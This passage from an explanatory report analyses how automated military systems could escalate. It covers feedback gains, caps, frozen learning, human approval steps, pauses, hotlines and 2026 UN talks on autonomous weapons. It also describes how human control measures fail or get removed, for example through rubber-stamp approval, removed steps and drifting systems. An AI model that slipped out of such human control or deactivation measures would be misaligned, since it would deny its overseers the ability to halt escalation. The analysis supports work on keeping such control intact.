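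Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They deliberately chose a weak model as a hard test, and they are right that easy changes can make a large difference. But they tested only one model in one scenario. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation could have received a low score by giving up everything it was supposed to protect.

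The larger gap is that every nation ran on the same treated model, so each calm nation faced seven equally calm ones. The study therefore does not show what happens when only one side is treated. The other nations might calm down in response, or they might take advantage. The study also cannot show whether each nation simply chose milder actions or reacted less strongly to the others. Treating one nation and leaving the other seven unchanged would be a simple way to find out.

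### Settling in a bad place

Most of these changes to learning are meant to make policies settle, but they can settle on a poor outcome. In the game of light and heavy patrols, win-or-learn-fast is guaranteed to lead both countries to the costly stable outcome and keep them there.

Stability can also favor one side. Lauffer and colleagues ran their method on chicken, a game in which two aggressive players lose 10 each, while an aggressive player facing a cautious one gains 1 and the cautious one loses 1. They trained one agent to keep the other's reward low. It learned to be aggressive every time, and the other learned to give way permanently to that threat, so the agents neither cycled nor collided.

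Even when a good equilibrium exists, learners may not stay in it. Suppose two countries can each withdraw their boats from a strait or keep them there. If both withdraw, each gets 4, and if both stay, each gets 3. A country that withdraws alone gets 1, while the other gets 3. Both withdrawing and both staying are equilibria, but both countries do better if they withdraw. Garrido-Merchán calculates how much time players spend in each equilibrium of a game with these payoffs when they revise their choices one at a time, usually picking the better action but sometimes making a mistake. With frequent mistakes, they spend 26 percent of the time in the better equilibrium and 43 percent in the worse one. With fewer mistakes, the figures are 12 and 85 percent. When mistakes are very rare, they spend 99.995 percent of the time in the worse equilibrium.

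So the calmer the learning becomes, the more consistently the two countries stay in the strait, even though both would do better if both withdrew. Withdrawing is worthwhile only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to withdraw as well, and occasional mistakes are enough to destroy that confidence. More training would not help, because the problem lies in the payoffs. If a country that withdrew alone got 2.5 instead of 1, perhaps because a neutral coast guard protected its fishing boats, withdrawing would be worthwhile whenever the other side was more than one-third likely to do the same. The same learners, making the same rare mistakes, would then leave the strait empty nearly all the time.

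## Limits on action, pauses and agreements between adversaries

A government cannot be sure what its own system will learn, let alone a rival's. But it can restrict what its own system is able to do, require a person to approve certain steps, or agree with the rival on rules of conduct.

### Caps on force, area and time

Suppose A and B follow the original patrol rule, in which each side sends 10 percent more than the other last sent, and both governments set a cap. Starting from 10, the two sides reach it after this many replies:

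| Cap on each side | Replies until a side reaches it | Time for boats (6 hours per reply) | Time for cyber attacks (2 seconds per reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 30 hours | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 12 | 3 days | 24 seconds |
| 60 | 19 | just under 5 days | 38 seconds |
| 120 | 27 | just under 7 days | 54 seconds |

A cap of 30 boats per government limits the strait to 60 boats. It doesn't remove the cause of the escalation, because the feedback gain is still 1.21. If both governments pulled back to 10 boats each and kept their old rules, their patrols would reach the cap again after another 12 replies. A lower cap also leaves people less time to react, since halving it means the patrols reach it about seven replies sooner.

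One government can cap its own side without the other's consent. If only A stops at 30 boats, B sends 33 and then stops too, because A's number is no longer rising. This ends the escalation but leaves A outnumbered for as long as the standoff lasts. A's cap would not restrain B if B's system added boats regardless of what A did.

Diplomats have discussed limits on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can find and attack targets without human intervention. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a UN group of governmental experts, would have states restrict the types of target such a weapon may attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many engagements it may carry out by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants similar limits, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

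These proposals are mainly meant to protect civilians, and a cap that does this may not contain escalation. A limit of five engagements per drone still allows a swarm of 200 drones to carry out 1,000. A weapon that switches itself off after half an hour can take part in the whole of a one-minute exchange. Escalation can also shift to actions the cap doesn't cover. For example, two fleets that have reached their limit on boats may start jamming each other's radios.

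### Frozen learning and limited replies

A government can stop its system from learning in the field, so that the deployed policy is the one its engineers tested. It can do this alone, but the other side's system may keep learning. In the earlier example, where both systems' ratios rose by 0.1 percent a day, the gain passed 1 after 106 days. If only A freezes its system, the gain still passes 1, but after 211 days.

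A frozen policy also gives an opponent a fixed target to study, as the attackers who beat KataGo showed. Military commanders will therefore want updates, and each update needs new tests. Designers would also have to limit the history in a language-model agent's prompt to freeze its behavior, which might remove the record that the last three alarms were false.

The experts' draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports a concern that the word "significantly" leaves a gap, because AI systems are continuously updated. The drift of 0.1 percent a day shows how the gap could matter, since changes that are insignificant on any single day add up until a damped contest becomes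 a runaway.

Adversaries can also limit each response relative to the provocation, for example by promising to send no more than 0.9 boats for each boat they meet. A can adopt such a limit alone, but the gain still depends on B. Unlike a fixed cap, this limit acts on the cause of the escalation and still lets A respond to a large threat with a large force.

However, the ceiling is applied to the number of boats a system counts, which may be wrong. Suppose both sides keep to 0.9, but decoys and radar clutter lead each to count 30 percent too many boats. Each side then sends 1.17 boats for each actual boat, and the gain is 1.37. The total response can also exceed the ceiling if several systems answer one provocation. If three of A's squadrons each respond to the same patrol at 0.9, together they send 2.7 boats for each boat they meet. So the ceiling has to cover the whole force and leave a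 margin for counting errors.

### Human approval at set steps

A person who refuses to approve the next step breaks the loop, whatever the system recommends. One government's refusal can be enough, because the loop needs replies from both sides. Requiring approval is most useful at steps the rival would regard as a threshold, such as the first shot or the first attack on its territory. An officer who also had to approve every extra boat would soon approve them by habit.

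Suppose an escalation has to pass three such steps, and an officer at each one independently refuses 30 percent of the time. It passes all three about 34 percent of the time. If the officers refuse only 2 percent of the time, it passes all three about 94 percent of the time, although a diagram of the chain of command would be the same in both cases.

Refusal rates are likely to be low in a crisis. Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the Red Cross, said in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that people tend to trust automated systems, and more so when they are tired, stressed or rushed. He noted that soldiers work under these conditions.

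In the fastest exchanges, people don't have time to approve each response. If a missile arrives in 20 seconds and an officer needs 30 to decide, the government must either accept the hit or approve certain responses in advance. Advance approval is another cap, since it fixes what the system may do and no one judges the particular case. Governments can also remove an approval step as easily as they add one, and players in RAND's war game removed such steps to show resolve.

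### Why pauses work in markets

An automatic pause stops all activity for a fixed time when events reach a trigger point. The five-second halt in the 2010 crash was one, and US stock exchanges now have two further kinds. One stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. Trading stops again if the fall reaches 13 percent, and ends for the day if it reaches 20 percent. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7 percent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread.

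The other kind, which regulators introduced in response to the 2010 crash, covers individual shares. A share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

These rules depend on an authority that every trader has to obey. A halt stops trading on every exchange at the same time, so no trader loses an advantage by stopping. Exchanges can also cancel clearly mistaken trades. And a pause lets outside buyers come in, whereas outsiders who join a military crisis are more likely to make things worse.

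Even with an authority in charge, a badly designed pause can speed up the movement it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 percent and for the rest of the day after they fell 7 percent. Prices passed both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading was halted. Commanders who knew a pause was coming would have the same reason to attack before it began.

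Pauses would help most in fast exchanges. At the gain of 1.21, an automated cyber exchange grows tenfold in about 50 seconds. If both sides stopped for an hour each time the number of attacks doubled, tenfold growth would take just over three hours, giving officials time to change the rules the systems follow. An exchange between patrol boats takes about six days to grow tenfold, so three extra hours would hardly matter.

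Both sides have to pause, because if only one does, the other can keep attacking. Even if both agree to pause, one side might use the time to move its forces, or deliberately trigger a pause whenever it was losing. A drone with no radio link cannot pause unless its makers have given it a timer that switches it off.

### What adversaries could use instead

Hostile governments have partial substitutes for an exchange's authority. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carrier aircraft flew toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were in the air before Soviet commanders could guess at the reason.

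A call between leaders cannot interrupt a ten-second exchange of fire, but it might stop their governments from treating the exchange as a deliberate attack if both sides take the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary. Two automated systems could send each other accident notices much faster, but each side would have a reason to label deliberate attacks as accidents. A notice would be more convincing if the sender also took a step the other side could see, such as withdrawing the boat that had fired.

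Governments could also mark their uncrewed boats with a distinctive light or radio signal. A commander who knew a boat had no crew might see its odd behavior as a malfunction, and would know that sinking it would kill nobody. But the marks would make the boats easier to find and attack, and a navy could put them on crewed ships to deceive its rival.

Agreed exclusion zones instead keep the systems apart. If A's armed boats stay in the western half of the strait and B's in the eastern half, they meet less often, so there are fewer encounters that could start a spiral. The zones don't change the gain, so an encounter at the boundary could escalate just as before. Zones have a great advantage over limits on software because each side can use radar to check that the other is complying.

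The Incidents at Sea Agreement may be the best model. The American and Soviet navies negotiated it after years of collisions and dangerous maneuvers, and the two governments signed it in May 1972. It requires captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions when maneuvering close by, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also requires advance warning of dangerous exercises. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

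The agreement covered only conduct that a captain could see from his own bridge. It set no limit on the number of ships and gave neither side access to the other's equipment. Serious incidents became rarer afterward, but the agreement may not be the only reason, because relations between the superpowers were also improving. The agreement did not rule out deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

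Scharre and Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Designers could program many of these rules directly, such as keeping every uncrewed boat at least 500 meters from the other side's ships. A program would follow this rule more consistently than a tired captain, but it would need another rule for what to do if the other side's boat came closer.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

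The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the expert group adopted elements for a possible agreement, but they were weaker than many members wanted. A day earlier, the chair had said he was removing a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

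IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Governments also read the remaining text differently. Turkey said, in a United Nations transcript, that references to human judgment and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. Russia said, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that each state should decide what form human control takes. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

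The full membership ended its Geneva conference on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterward whether it should be binding.

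Even a binding version of the elements might do little about escalation between two systems. The December 2025 draft would prohibit weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. It ties this prohibition to the law of armed conflict, which deals with the harm an attack does and not with the enemy's reply. That weakens the argument that a weapon facing an unknown opponent would be prohibited because nobody can anticipate how the exchange will develop. The law of armed conflict also applies only once a conflict has begun, and boats in a disputed strait could escalate for weeks before anyone fired. The draft would not cover unarmed boats at all.

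A separate political declaration on the military use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader but not legally binding. It calls on states to maintain the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and to check that systems that keep learning have not lost critical safety features. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not, so it did not cover both sides of the rivalries in which people most often fear a flash war.

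Governments have gone a little further on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some commitment of this kind: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

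These are statements of policy, with no agreed definition of human control and no inspections. A Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, shows how little such a commitment might require. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that it monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the Soviet leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level officer on duty. A human would still have made the final decision, but probably with only minutes to decide and nobody to consult.

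### Why a government might refuse

A side that slows itself down may lose the engagement, and how much it loses depends on how its forces are arranged. Suppose A's officers need 30 seconds to approve a reply, and B's missile takes 20 seconds to hit. If A has 50 boats spread across the strait and B can strike only one at a time, A loses one boat by waiting. But A could lose the whole battle if a single command ship directs all 50. So a government that wants to be able to hold back can begin by spreading out its forces, which requires no agreement with anyone.

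Rivals also struggle to prove that they have limited their software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They have no comparable instrument for a trained neural network. Even if B's experts could understand every line of A's software, A could install a different version after they left.

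This favors limits with visible effects. B can count A's boats, see where they are, and check how many missile tubes each one carries. B can't tell from outside whether A's system has stopped learning or whether an officer approved the last shot. It could try to measure A's ratio by sending extra boats and counting the reply, but that would be a provocation, and A might respond differently in a real crisis.

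More troublingly, governments may gain from giving up control. Threats to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public to test whether automating such threats makes them more believable. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down.

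Automating a nuclear threat can make it more effective but also more dangerous. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value by backing down and 1,000 in a nuclear attack. It should back down if it thinks standing firm carries more than a 1 percent chance of attack. If it thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that a human leader would follow through, it stands firm. If automation raises the chance to 5 percent and the government recognizes this, it backs down, and the threat succeeds without being carried out. But if it misjudges the system and stands firm, the risk of a nuclear attack is ten times what it was with a human leader. If both sides automate threats over the same territory, neither leader may be able to back down in time.

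The experiment is useful evidence because some of its respondents were legislators, but the respondents were reacting to a hypothetical case and could assume the automation existed. A real government would have to convince its opponent that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, which is as hard to prove as a limit on software. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter during the Cold War, so the system could do little to deter an attack. A government that bluffed about automation might also lead its rival to build a real automated system.

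### The shared interest in avoiding accidents

Despite these incentives, even enemies have a reason to cooperate, because both lose from a war neither intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* traces this idea to Schelling, who treated war as a general-sum game in which adversaries can both gain from an agreement. The Cold War supports this idea. The superpowers set up the hotline even though they did not trust each other, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. They later limited missile defenses and eliminated a whole class of missiles.

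The hotline followed a crisis that might have ended in nuclear war, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement followed years of collisions. Governments may likewise wait for a serious accident between automated systems before they agree on rules for them, and if that accident unfolds fast enough, they might not get the chance. Agreements can also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

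Rivals could start with rules on notification and safe distances. These require neither side to reveal its software or accept a smaller force, and each government benefits from them even if it expects the other to cheat on larger matters. Notification works only if the information reaches the people or systems that must act on it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a possible missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. It was a research rocket whose launch Norway had announced weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. If the warning system were automated, the announcement would have to reach the software as well.
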